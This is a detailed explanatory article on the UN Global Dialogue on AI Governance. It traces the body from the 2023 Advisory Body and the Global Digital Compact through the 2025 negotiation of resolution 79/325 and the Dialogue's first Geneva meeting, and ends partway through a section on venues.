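# The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance: creation, mandate and first meetings

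## What the Global Dialogue is and how it fits into the United Nations

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly United Nations meeting about how the world should govern artificial intelligence. All 193 UN member states may take part, alongside companies, researchers, engineers and civil society groups, whom UN officials collectively call "stakeholders". The UN General Assembly created the Dialogue on 26 August 2025 and launched it in New York that September. Its first working meeting took place in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries, and the second will take place in New York on 3–4 May 2027. The Dialogue can produce a summary written by its two chairs and, from its second meeting, a set of "common understandings" among governments. It cannot make law, conclude a treaty, or oblige any state or company to do anything.

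The UN General Assembly founded the Dialogue in 2025 with resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*. The Assembly described the Dialogue as a "platform to discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned" and limited it to non-military AI. The same resolution created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts who present a yearly report to the Dialogue. The United Nations' *FAQ* states that the Dialogue "is not a negotiating forum".

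### The General Assembly, its sessions and its resolutions

The General Assembly is the part of the UN in which every member state has a seat and one vote. It meets in yearly sessions that open in September and have been numbered consecutively since the first in 1946. Resolutions are numbered by session, so resolution 79/325, which founded the Dialogue, is the 325th of the 79th session. That session ran from September 2024 to September 2025. In its opening weeks, the Assembly adopted resolution 79/1, the Pact for the Future. Annexed to the Pact is the Global Digital Compact, the agreement on digital cooperation in which states first promised to start the Dialogue. The Assembly adopted the founding resolution near the end of the same session.

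A resolution is a written text that the Assembly has formally adopted, and for member states it is a recommendation. Article 10 of the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, allows the Assembly to discuss almost anything and make recommendations about it. According to *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, a UN guide for organisers of student simulations of the Assembly, only Security Council resolutions can legally bind states. A state that joins a treaty signs it, usually gets its parliament's approval, and from then on owes the other parties what it promised. Resolution 79/325 is not a treaty, and a government that ignores the Dialogue breaks no law.

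The Assembly has firmer powers within the UN itself, where it approves the budget, sets up subsidiary bodies and assigns work to the Secretary-General, the UN's chief official. The wording of resolution 79/325 largely reflects this difference. The Assembly "establishes" the Panel and the Dialogue, "decides" to convene the Dialogue every year and "requests" staff support from the Secretary-General, but it only "encourages" states, companies and foundations to help pay for it. A single government therefore cannot cancel the meeting, but governments do not have to act on what their delegates hear there.

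### Consensus, votes and what each reveals

The Assembly adopts a resolution either by a vote, in which a majority is normally enough, or by consensus, without a vote. If 192 states agree on a text and one state asks for a vote, there is no consensus. Most resolutions pass by consensus. The World Federation of United Nations Associations' *General Assembly Simulation Handbook* (2026) puts the share at 72% for the Assembly's most recent session, while the UN's undated guide puts it at roughly 80%. States prefer consensus because a resolution is only a recommendation, and it is most likely to have an effect if every government has already accepted the wording. A state that lost a vote has little reason to carry out what the majority wanted.

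A state can accept a text without fully supporting it, though, and its delegate may explain any reservations from the floor. On 26 August 2025, delegates used both consensus and a recorded vote at the same meeting. According to the United Nations press record of that morning, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the AI resolution passed by consensus. The United States called for a recorded vote on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and lost it by 114 to 1, with 19 abstentions.

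So the American delegation was willing to stand alone that morning over a text it considered pointless, yet neither it nor any other delegation asked for a vote on the AI resolution, 79/325. That is decent evidence that no government found the resolution intolerable, but it gives little reason to think that the United States or any other country actually wanted a UN dialogue on AI. The UN's website for the Dialogue describes the resolution as "adopted by consensus", which does not mean that they did.

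### Who runs the meeting and who writes it up

The member states elect a President for each session of the Assembly, to serve for one year. *The GA Handbook* (Ruder, Nakano and Aeschlimann, 2017), a guide published by Switzerland's mission to the UN, describes an office with very little formal power. The President chairs the meetings and enforces the rules of procedure, but has no vote and no say in what the Assembly decides. The President can, however, bring people together. When a process looks delicate, the President may hand it to one or more permanent representatives, the ambassadors who head their countries' missions to the UN, and rely on them to build agreement among the other states.

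The Dialogue follows this practice. The President appoints two Co-Chairs for each meeting, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They choose the main topics and write the summary afterwards. Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia led the Geneva meeting. On 16 October 2026 the President named Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of the Republic of Korea for New York. Because no President serves a second term, a different one chose each pair. Continuity between the meetings therefore depends mainly on the written summary of the first, which the Assembly instructed the second pair of Co-Chairs to take into account.

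Diplomats distinguish between a negotiated text and a chair's summary. Delegates go through a negotiated text line by line, and any of them can hold up the whole document over a phrase. The result is often bland, but governments can quote it for years to any state that let it pass. A chair's summary is only its author's account of the meeting. The Co-Chairs' Summary of the Geneva meeting, for example, lists four areas of "emerging convergence", which the United Nations describes as the Co-Chairs' "own observations from the Dialogue, not a negotiated outcome document". No state adopted them, so no state can fairly be accused of breaking them.

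The UN presents the lack of formal negotiation as a deliberate choice that lets every country speak on an equal footing. This reasoning has some merit, because small delegations do badly in line-by-line drafting, which favors whoever has the most lawyers and patience. But a government that dislikes a sentence in the summary has no need to fight it, so its failure to object is almost no evidence of what it would accept in a formal negotiation.

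The New York meeting will differ from the pattern in one respect. Its Co-Chairs must hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas", which the first pair did not have to do. Seeking agreement among governments is much closer to negotiation, although the Assembly did not specify what form the understandings should take.

### The joint secretariat

Ambassadors have small staffs and other work, and somebody has to run the consultations, collect the written submissions (there were 1,532 for Geneva) and organise the sessions. Four existing UN bodies share that job. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release for the opening day, lists them:

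- The Executive Office of the Secretary-General is the personal office of the UN's chief official, in New York.
- The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), in Geneva, is the UN agency for digital technologies. Founded in 1865, it coordinates the use of radio frequencies and satellite orbits and sets technical standards, and it counts over 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations among its members besides 194 states.
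- The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates digital policy across the UN system and supports states in carrying out the Global Digital Compact.
- UNESCO, in Paris, is the agency for education, science and culture. Its member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in 2021.

The arrangement looks cumbersome, probably largely because of limited funding. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General for support "within existing resources and mandates", which ruled out a new office with its own budget. It also means that the Dialogue depends on bodies that answer to different authorities. The Executive Office and the digital office report to the Secretary-General, whereas ITU and UNESCO have their own member states and governing councils. ITU and UNESCO coordinated the first session, which took place back-to-back with ITU's annual AI for Good Global Summit in the same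 Geneva convention centre.

### Where else governments discuss AI

Governments were already discussing AI in several other forums before the Dialogue existed. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, has its Hiroshima AI Process. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies, maintains a set of AI principles, and the G20 of large economies has also taken up the subject. A series of AI summits has moved from the United Kingdom to South Korea, France and India. Taking part in any of these depends on membership or the host's invitation, and most states do not belong to the G7, the OECD or the G20. The Dialogue is open to every UN member by right. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an article by three international lawyers on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, calls it the first universal forum with a General Assembly mandate in which governments and others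 can deliberate together on AI governance. The article adds that the Dialogue does not replace the smaller forums and might connect them.

The Global Dialogue is new in being a standing yearly meeting on AI governance as a whole, held under the Assembly's authority, with companies and civil society taking part. Near-universal agreement on AI already existed, since all of UNESCO's member states had backed its 2021 Recommendation. In the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), Joris de Mooij sees the advantage in the forum's mix of universality and legitimacy, with all countries on formally equal terms. He adds that the more states a forum includes, the harder it becomes to get past the lowest common denominator. The G7, by comparison, needs agreement among only seven governments.

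The UN also hosts other AI talks that are easy to confuse with the Dialogue. Diplomats discuss autonomous weapons in a separate process. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, interviewed by Goldberg in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, treats the politics of military AI as distinct from those of AI governance more broadly. On 23 November 2026 the UN and Barbados held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown. Goldberg's *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* reported beforehand that the hosts did not intend to negotiate formal rules there either. Resolution 79/325 does not provide for that summit.

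### The other "AI Governance Dialogue"

The Global Dialogue is most likely to be confused with the "AI Governance Dialogue", which ITU held in Geneva on 10 July 2025 as part of that year's AI for Good summit, nearly seven weeks before the Assembly created the Global Dialogue. Like the Global Dialogue, it had two co-chairs from different parts of the world who issued a summary. *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025) covers ten points, including technical standards, the environmental costs of AI and the governance of computing power and large models. Majed Al Mesmar heads the telecommunications regulator of the United Arab Emirates, and Anne Bouverot was France's special envoy for AI. Neither was a permanent representative, and the President of the General Assembly had no part in the event, which ITU organised with 53 UN entities.

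ITU treats the two events as separate. In *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), it offers the ten points as a possible "valuable input" for the UN's Global Dialogue. They have no status beyond that, and nothing from the 2025 event feeds automatically into the Assembly's decisions. The UN adds to the confusion by shortening the name of its own meeting to "the AI Dialogue". A summary dated July 2025, or one with "Ten Pillars" in its title, comes from the ITU event.

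The New York launch in September 2025 was an informal meeting that the President of the Assembly chaired during the high-level week, when heads of state and government give their yearly speeches. It does not count as the first Dialogue, which was held in Geneva. The Assembly gave the "second Dialogue" the duty to seek common understandings, so that duty falls to the New York meeting in 2027.

### Timeline, 2023–2027

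The idea came from the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, an expert group that Secretary-General António Guterres set up in October 2023. According to IISD's *UN Calls for Inputs to Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the group recommended both the Panel and the Dialogue before states wrote them into the Compact. At the high-level review of the Compact, the Assembly may decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue. States agreed only that the review should fall within the 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. De Mooij, in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), gives September 2027 as the date. On that schedule, governments will have two Dialogues to judge by, and the review will come about four months after the second.

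| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | Guterres sets up the Advisory Body |
| September 2024 | The Advisory Body publishes its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*; on 22 September member states adopt the Pact for the Future, with the Global Digital Compact as an annex |
| 26 August 2025 | The General Assembly adopts resolution 79/325 |
| September 2025 | The President of the Assembly chairs the launch meeting in New York |
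| 1 July 2026 | The Panel publishes its preliminary report |
| 6–7 July 2026 | The first Dialogue meets in Geneva |
| 8 September 2026 | López and Tammsaar release the Co-Chairs' Summary |
| 16 October 2026 | The President of the Assembly appoints Williams and Cha as Co-Chairs |
| 3–4 May 2027 | The second Dialogue meets in New York |
| September 2027 | The Assembly holds its high-level review of the Compact |

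## The advisory body and the Global Digital Compact, 2023–2024

Guterres had suggested the Advisory Body in his 2020 plan for digital cooperation and convened it on 26 October 2023 for twelve months. According to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, its 39 members were chosen from over 2,000 nominations. They came from 33 countries and from government, business and civil society. They served in a personal capacity, so they could write without foreign ministries' approval, but no government had agreed to what they wrote.

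The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI published an interim report on 21 December 2023, less than two months after it began work. The report set out five principles for any new international institution. AI governance should include everyone and benefit everyone, serve the public interest, develop in step with rules on data, be universal and "networked", and rest on the UN Charter, human rights law and other agreed commitments. The members left the choice of institutions for later and spent much of 2024 consulting, holding 18 "deep dives" with more than 500 experts and receiving over 250 written submissions. They published the final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, on 19 September 2024. They called it a "majority consensus", meaning that no member had to endorse all of it.

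### Who was outside the existing initiatives

The members' central complaint was a "global governance deficit". Governments, companies and international organisations had by then produced hundreds of guides, frameworks and sets of principles on AI, but none was both global in reach and comprehensive in coverage. To show who was missing, the Advisory Body took seven prominent initiatives from outside the UN and counted which countries had joined each. The sample consisted of:

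- the AI principles of the OECD and those of the G20, both from 2019
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- a 2022 ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, a forum of mostly wealthy countries
- a 2023 statement by G7 ministers
- the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley in 2023 and Seoul in 2024

Seven countries had joined all seven initiatives, and 118 of the UN's 193 members had joined none. The Advisory Body broke the 118 down by the regional groups into which UN members sort themselves:

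| Regional group | Members | In none of the seven initiatives (September 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 48 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 |

These numbers became the standard argument for a UN forum, and *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024), the press release for the report, opened its account of the problem with them. The figure of seven is weaker than it looks because one of the sampled documents was a G7 statement, so no country outside the G7 could have joined everything. The seven countries that did are the G7 members. The figure of 118 holds up better, because endorsing any one of the documents was enough to take a country off the list. But the Advisory Body deliberately left out UN texts, including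 UNESCO's near-universal Recommendation of 2021. The count therefore shows that three-fifths of the world's countries had endorsed none of the sampled documents, but not that they had no part in any international text on AI.

The members also found too little coordination and too little implementation. Their example of poor coordination was technical standards. The main standards bodies had 117 AI-related standards by June 2024, up from 3 in 2018, but had no agreed definitions of words such as "fairness" or "transparency". On implementation, the members thought commitments meant little to countries without the means to act on them. They reported that none of the world's top 100 computing clusters capable of training large AI models was in a developing country, but noted in a footnote that their ranking was only a proxy, since most of these clusters lack the chips that advanced AI needs.

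To assess AI's risks, the Advisory Body drew on a May 2024 poll of 348 AI experts from 68 countries. Seven in ten were concerned or very concerned that harms from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread over the following 18 months. Of the experts, 78% were worried about damage to the integrity of information, and 75% about states using AI in armed conflict. Fewer than half expressed the same concern about unintended harms, such as AI systems acting autonomously in ways nobody wanted.

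### Seven recommendations and no agency

The Advisory Body made seven recommendations:

1. An international scientific panel would report every year on AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties.
2. A policy dialogue on AI governance would meet twice a year alongside existing UN meetings.
3. An AI standards exchange would keep a register of definitions and standards for evaluating AI systems and identify gaps.
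4. A capacity development network would connect UN-affiliated centres that offer training, computing power and data.
5. A global fund would help countries that could not otherwise obtain computing power, models and data.
6. A global data framework would set common definitions and standards for the data on which developers train AI.
7. A small AI office in the UN Secretariat, reporting to the Secretary-General, would support the other six.

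The advisory body's members considered recommending an international AI agency but decided against it for the time being, citing the practical difficulty of building large international institutions. Guterres and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had both called for an organisation similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The members added that if the risks became more acute, the world might need monitoring, verification and enforcement, which none of their seven proposals would provide.

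Some critics objected to the idea of consolidation itself. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) argue that many overlapping forums can adapt to a fast-moving technology better than a central one, and that if some fail, others carry on. Like de Mooij, they expect common ground to shrink as a forum grows, and they see limited room for deep cooperation between the United States and China in bodies such as the UN.

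This is a good argument against an AI version of the nuclear agency, but it is weaker against the Advisory Body's position. Its members wanted a "networked institutional approach" and saw the UN as a connector between the OECD, the G7, the AI summits and others. How much a universal forum would add to that network remains in dispute. The Advisory Body's best answer is that it would bring in the 118 countries, which would fix the problem of representation but probably make agreements vaguer.

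### The policy dialogue the experts proposed

The Global Dialogue grew directly out of Recommendation 2. The Advisory Body proposed an intergovernmental and "multi-stakeholder" meeting, open to all member states and with input from companies and civil society. It would begin alongside existing meetings in New York and Geneva, and the members compared it to the high-level political forum, the UN's regular gathering on its development goals. It would meet twice a year, with one meeting focused on opportunities and the other on risks. At each meeting, governments would present their national approaches in one part, and technology companies, civil society and other outsiders would contribute in another.

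The members gave the dialogue four purposes. Participants would share good practice in governing AI, with attention to development and human rights. They would promote "common understandings" of how public and private developers and users implemented governance measures, so that different countries' rules could work together. They would discuss the scientific panel's reports. Governments would also voluntarily report significant AI incidents that had "stretched or exceeded the capacity of State agencies to respond".

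The last purpose, incident reporting, was the most concrete. Sharing good practice can mean almost anything, but a government that reports an incident has to disclose a particular failure, including the limits of its own agencies. Many governments would be reluctant to do that in front of 192 others, even if reporting were voluntary. If they had reported incidents anyway, the dialogue would have collected information that no other universal forum was set up to collect.

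The members compared the panel and the dialogue to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science, and the yearly UN climate conference. Both arrangements have scientists inform governments, but at climate conferences governments also negotiate decisions under treaties. The Advisory Body proposed no treaty on AI, and the members wrote that their dialogue "does not mean global governance of all aspects of AI".

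### Two resolutions, one American and one Chinese

While the experts were still working, the General Assembly adopted by consensus its first two resolutions devoted to AI, which concern only civilian uses. Resolution 79/325 recalls both in its opening lines.

The United States led the work on resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems*, which the UN General Assembly adopted on 21 March 2024. The American delegate said her country had worked with over 120 others on the text, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*. China was not among the 55 sponsors named on the draft of 11 March, but it was one of the 123 sponsors by the time the resolution was adopted.

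The longest part of the resolution lists practices governments should encourage, including testing AI systems before release, letting users and outsiders report faults and misuse, labelling AI-generated content, protecting personal data and keeping humans in charge of automated decisions that affect people. In its strongest passage, the Assembly calls on states to stop using AI systems that are impossible to operate in compliance with human rights law.

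China led on resolution 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*, which the UN General Assembly adopted on 1 July 2024 with over 140 sponsors and American support. The resolution deals almost entirely with what richer countries should do for poorer ones. It encourages governments to offer training courses, joint laboratories, technical assistance and the transfer of technology "on mutually agreed terms". It contains little on safeguards beyond a general statement that AI should be safe, secure and trustworthy.

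China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called the two resolutions complementary in ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. He described the American one as "more general" and the Chinese one as focused on capacity-building, meaning the skills, computing power and institutions that countries need to use and govern AI. His description is fair, and the two texts overlap considerably. In the first numbered paragraph of each, the Assembly resolves to bridge "the artificial intelligence and other digital divides between and within countries". The American text also has a long passage on help for developing countries. The resolutions differ in how much space they give to controlling AI and how much to sharing it.

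Despite the shared wording, the United States and China disagreed more sharply about the business environment for AI. In the Chinese-led resolution, the Assembly calls on the international community to provide a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. Fu said that American policy did not foster one, and he attacked a rule that the US Treasury had proposed ten days earlier to restrict American investment in Chinese AI and computer chips. The American-led resolution already contained almost the same phrase, but there the Assembly only recognises a need for more collaboration to create such an environment. Both governments could accept the wording because neither resolution applied it to export controls or investment rules.

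The two governments also differed on the UN's role. Fu said that China wanted to highlight the UN's central role in AI governance, but the resolution his delegation had steered through supports a "central and coordinating role" for the UN only in international development cooperation. Although the resolution had more than 140 sponsors, China did not get agreement that AI governance should centre on the UN, or perhaps did not seek it.

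### How the Compact's wording changed

Diplomats negotiated the Global Digital Compact while the Advisory Body was working. The zero draft of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024), its first full text, is dated 1 April 2024 and already includes a scientific panel and an "annual global dialogue on AI governance". The Advisory Body's final report appeared more than five months later, three days before member states adopted the Compact on 22 September, so states cannot have shaped the Compact in response to it. The Advisory Body's ideas probably reached the negotiators through its interim report, the consultations and contact between the two processes.

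The zero draft proposed a dialogue largely among specialists, including experts from civil society, universities, companies and the government AI safety institutes that some countries had set up to test advanced AI models. They would work on common approaches to risk management and safety, and promote safety standards that came out of the AI summits. A dialogue centred on the institutes would have had a much clearer subject, but it might have reproduced the imbalance that the Advisory Body was complaining about, because few countries had a safety institute in 2024 and most of those were wealthy.

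The zero draft was also more demanding in other ways. The panel would report every six months and give early warning where necessary. A global fund for AI would start in 2025 with a target of 100 million US dollars in voluntary contributions. States would review the Compact every two years, beginning in the Assembly's 80th session, which ended in September 2026. If that schedule had been kept, governments would have begun reviewing the Compact after at most one Dialogue.

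The heading of the Compact's section on AI changed during the talks. In April, the objective was to "govern emerging technologies, including Artificial Intelligence, for humanity". By 26 June, in the second revision of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024), it was to "enhance international governance" of AI and emerging technologies. The heading in the third revision, the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024) of 11 July, mentioned only AI. Negotiators circulated that revision under a silence procedure, in which a text passes unless a state objects before a deadline. They also weakened the description of the UN's part in supporting international AI governance, from a "central role" in the zero draft to an "important role" in the adopted Compact.

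ITU's *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence* reproduces paragraph 56 of the final Compact, in which states commit to establish a Panel "with balanced geographic representation" that will promote scientific understanding through "evidence-based impact, risk and opportunity assessments". They also commit to "initiate, within the United Nations, a Global Dialogue on AI Governance" involving governments and all relevant stakeholders, on the margins of existing UN conferences and meetings. They do not say how often it will meet, who will chair it or what it will produce. The preceding paragraph lists broader aims for AI, such as interoperable governance, help for developing countries and "robust human oversight", but assigns none of them to the Dialogue.

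### What governments kept from the experts' plan

Set against the Advisory Body's seven recommendations, the Compact looks like this:

| Recommendation | What states agreed in the Compact | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel with yearly reports, quarterly digests and special reports on new risks | A Panel, with no reporting schedule | Taken up, details postponed |
| Policy dialogue twice a year, including reports of AI incidents | A Dialogue, with no frequency and no mention of incidents | Taken up in a weaker form |
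| Standards exchange | A call on standards bodies to work together | Weakened |
| Capacity development network | Partnerships and use of existing programmes | Weakened |
| Global fund | A request that the Secretary-General develop voluntary financing options | Postponed |
| Framework for AI training data | A working group on data governance in general | Replaced |
| AI office in the Secretariat | A request for a proposal for an office covering all digital technologies | Broadened |

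Governments took up the recommendations for an expert panel and a global dialogue. They deferred the fund and did not adopt the network or the standards exchange as new institutions. Cost is the obvious explanation, since a panel of unpaid experts and a dialogue attached to other meetings cost little. According to IISD (2025), the Secretary-General's report on financing options appeared during the Assembly's 80th session, a year after the Compact.

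The office does not fit that pattern neatly, because states let it go ahead even though it needed staff. But it could build on the existing office of the Secretary-General's envoy on technology. The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, one of the four bodies that support the Dialogue, grew out of the envoy's office. It has a much wider brief than the AI office the experts had in mind.

The biggest loss for the Dialogue was incident reporting, which is missing from the zero draft, the Compact and General Assembly resolution 79/325. The phrase "common understandings", from the Advisory Body's recommendation, returned in 2025 as the name for what governments must try to agree at the second Dialogue. The Advisory Body had meant it more narrowly, for the practical measures that developers and users of AI should take.

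The Dialogue's restriction to civilian AI also goes back to the *Global Digital Compact*, in which states limited all commitments to "the non-military domain". The Advisory Body wanted its proposed office to concentrate on civilian uses too, so the restriction did not go against its advice.

Member states left the rest to further talks. They asked the President of the General Assembly to appoint two co-facilitators, one from a developed and one from a developing country, to work out terms of reference for the Panel and the Dialogue during the 79th session.

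## Negotiating the terms of reference, January–August 2025

The President of the General Assembly, Philémon Yang, chose the two co-facilitators in November 2024. They were Maritza Chan Valverde and Héctor José Gómez Hernández, the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain, according to the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025). Their job was to write a draft, hear delegations' objections, and revise it until none remained.

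The United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* (2025), the web page for the talks, lists twelve meetings with member states between 17 January and 11 June, but only two with companies, academics and civil society, on 18 February and 2 April. It also lists a three-week window in February for written comments. The two meetings with outside groups took place before the first revision, so these groups had no scheduled session on any of the changes described below.

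The co-facilitators met states on 17 January and 19 February, then set out their ideas on 28 February in the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025). They envisaged a Panel that would assess AI at least once a year, give early warnings and "initiate targeted research" on gaps in capacity-building. A selection committee would oversee nominations. The Dialogue would meet at least once a year, with "connected" tracks for governments and for everyone else, and would produce only "non-binding outputs".

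### What the Group of 77 wanted

The best-documented positions in the talks are those of the Group of 77, the main coalition of developing countries at the UN, which negotiates jointly with China. Iraq spoke for the group and Kenya handled the detailed negotiations. On 17 January, Iraq delivered the group's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025), which contained little on the Dialogue beyond a wish for wide participation and a "strong intergovernmental foundation".

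By 19 February the G77 wanted the Panel to resemble the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, with a plenary of government representatives, a bureau elected by member states, and independent scientists in the working groups. Under its proposal for the Dialogue, governments would discuss regulation, voluntary commitments and standards in one track, while academics, companies and civil society discussed technical and ethical questions in another. The Dialogue would lead to policy recommendations and "shared governance frameworks".

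On 14 March the G77 responded to the elements paper and rejected much of it:

- It saw no need for a selection committee, because states would elect the bureau and the scientists would be chosen on set criteria.
- It opposed merging the Dialogue with existing UN meetings, which might reduce it to a coordination mechanism.
- It rejected "connected" tracks, because it wanted governments to lead on policy and outsiders to supply technical and ethical advice.
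- It argued that a yearly meeting should stay in one place, since moving it could make it harder for developing countries to take part.
- It did not want the high-level review to cover the Panel or the Dialogue.

The International Chamber of Commerce, which represents business, had nearly the opposite worry. Its comments on the zero draft (ICC, 2025) welcomed non-binding outcomes because participants could then share experience "instead of becoming drawn into negotiations over wording of text". At the adoption meeting, Denmark's delegate said the European Union's priorities were the Panel's scientific independence and a Dialogue open to stakeholders.

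### The drafts side by side

The co-facilitators issued a zero draft on 19 March, five days after the Group of 77's statement, and four revisions by 17 July. The table compares the drafts on the four points where the wording changed most often. The entries for revision 1 rely on a summary by CADE, a civil society project that followed the talks (*Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, 2025).

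| Text | Military AI | The Panel and who chooses it | Outcome beyond the Co-Chairs' summary | Review in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 19 March | No exclusion in the numbered paragraphs | 20 experts appointed by the Secretary-General, 40 advisers elected by the Assembly | None | Panel and Dialogue "shall be reviewed" |
| Revision 1, 15 May | No exclusion in CADE's summary | 40 members, chosen by an appointment committee | A declaration for the Assembly to adopt | Review planned |
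| Revision 2, 4 June | Compact described as non-military | 40 members, recommended by the Secretary-General and appointed by the Assembly | A chapter on AI in the review of the Compact | "Shall be reviewed" |
| Revision 3, 24 June | Resolution focuses on non-military AI | As in revision 2, with at most two members per nationality | A separate Assembly resolution on AI governance | Continuation "may be considered and decided" |
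| Revision 4, 17 July | Panel's and Dialogue's activities limited to non-military AI | As in revision 2, with at most two members per affiliation | A declaration that stakeholders could endorse | As in revision 3 |
| Adopted text, 26 August | As in revision 4 | As in revision 2, with at most two members per nationality or affiliation | "Common understandings" | As in revision 3 |

### Who would choose the scientists

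The co-facilitators' zero draft split the Panel into two committees. The Secretary-General would appoint a 20-member Expert Committee to direct the work, and the Assembly would elect a 40-member Advisory Committee to contribute to it. Each regional group would have eight advisory seats, so Eastern Europe, with 23 member states, would have as many as Africa, with 54.

Revision 1 replaced both committees with a single 40-member Panel. A 20-member Independent Appointment Committee would choose the Panel's members. The Secretary-General would appoint ten members of the committee, and a new "Plenary on AI" would elect the other ten from state nominees. The Plenary would be a subsidiary body of the Assembly and meet twice a year. The co-facilitators had combined a standing body of governments, which the Group of 77 wanted, with a selection committee, which the group had rejected.

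The next draft, revision 2 of the UN General Assembly text, dropped both the Plenary and the committee. Under it, the Secretary-General would launch an open call and recommend "a closed list of forty members" for the Assembly to appoint. Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), a commentary by a digital rights organisation, called this draft "a clear regression" and urged states to restore a broader role for stakeholders in choosing the Panel.

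The co-facilitators dropped the word "closed" in revision 3, but the list still had 40 names for 40 seats. A majority of states could reject the list but could not choose among the candidates. The Assembly therefore has mostly a veto over the Panel's appointment, which gives it much less power than the elections the Group of 77 had asked for.

States gained a little more influence over nominations at the end of the negotiations. Revisions 2 and 3 required the Secretary-General to give due consideration to nominations from member states and to "other nominations". Revision 4 dropped this requirement. The text adopted by the UN General Assembly restored it, but only for member states' nominations. No source attributes this change to the Group of 77, but its delegates had pressed for "meaningful participation in nomination processes".

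Revision 4 also no longer had a limit on members of the same nationality. It capped only the number with the same affiliation, so a country with many AI researchers could have filled more than two seats if its members worked for different employers. The adopted text has both caps, which protects smaller countries better.

The Panel's scientific remit narrowed early on. The Group of 77 wanted the Panel to be able to commission studies where knowledge was missing, particularly for developing countries. The International Chamber of Commerce wanted the text to rule out new research explicitly. From revision 1 onwards, the Panel's task was to synthesise and analyse existing research, and the drafts no longer included the early warnings mentioned in the elements paper. This matches the Chamber's request, but the EU or individual governments may have wanted the same thing, and there is no record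 of who persuaded the co-facilitators.

### The impasse in June

The co-facilitators hoped to finish in June. In their letter of 4 June, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) described revision 2 as containing "bridging proposals" on points where delegations still disagreed. They planned one more consultation on 11 June and a silence procedure shortly afterwards. On 17 June, Global Partners Digital reported that the Group of 77 and China had said they could not support the draft. The group wanted institutions that would prioritize helping developing countries shape their own AI policies and laws.

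Revision 2 of the UN General Assembly text listed "capacity gaps" as a topic for the Dialogue, without further detail, and had no separate provision on capacity-building. One week after that report, the co-facilitators published revision 3, which expanded the phrase into a clause on access to AI applications, high-performance computing and related skills. They also added a paragraph on how UN agencies would help with capacity-building, and made open-source software, open data and open AI models a topic for the Dialogue.

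Given the timing, most of these additions were very likely concessions to the Group of 77. They placed little burden on other governments, since none required a state to provide money or computing power.

Revision 4 weakened the new paragraph on UN agencies. In revision 3, the Assembly "decides" that the work of the Panel and the Dialogue "shall contribute" to the agencies' efforts. In revision 4, it "stresses" that this work "will contribute" and "encourages" the agencies to take it into consideration. CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) presents this as a strengthening, which is hard to accept because the new wording replaces a decision with an expectation.

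### Hardening the military exclusion

States had already limited the Compact to non-military matters in 2024, but the scope of that exclusion changed in 2025. In the preamble of revision 2, the co-facilitators only described the Compact as setting out commitments and actions "to be undertaken in the non-military domain". Global Partners Digital still treated this as a new limit and warned that it could exclude many dual-use systems (those with both civilian and military uses) that affect human rights.

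In revision 3, the limit applied to the resolution itself, which "does not touch the development or use of artificial intelligence for military purposes". A delegate could still have argued that this wording did not prevent the Dialogue from discussing a military question once it met.

Revision 4 of the UN General Assembly text removed that argument by also covering "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue", and the adopted wording is almost identical. No source names the governments that asked for the tighter language.

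### Where to meet and whom to admit

The zero draft proposed holding the first Dialogue in New York in September 2025 and the second in Geneva in 2026, and invited states to offer to host later ones. Delegations were still negotiating in July, so a full meeting that September would have taken place only weeks after the resolution was adopted and before there was a Panel to report to it.

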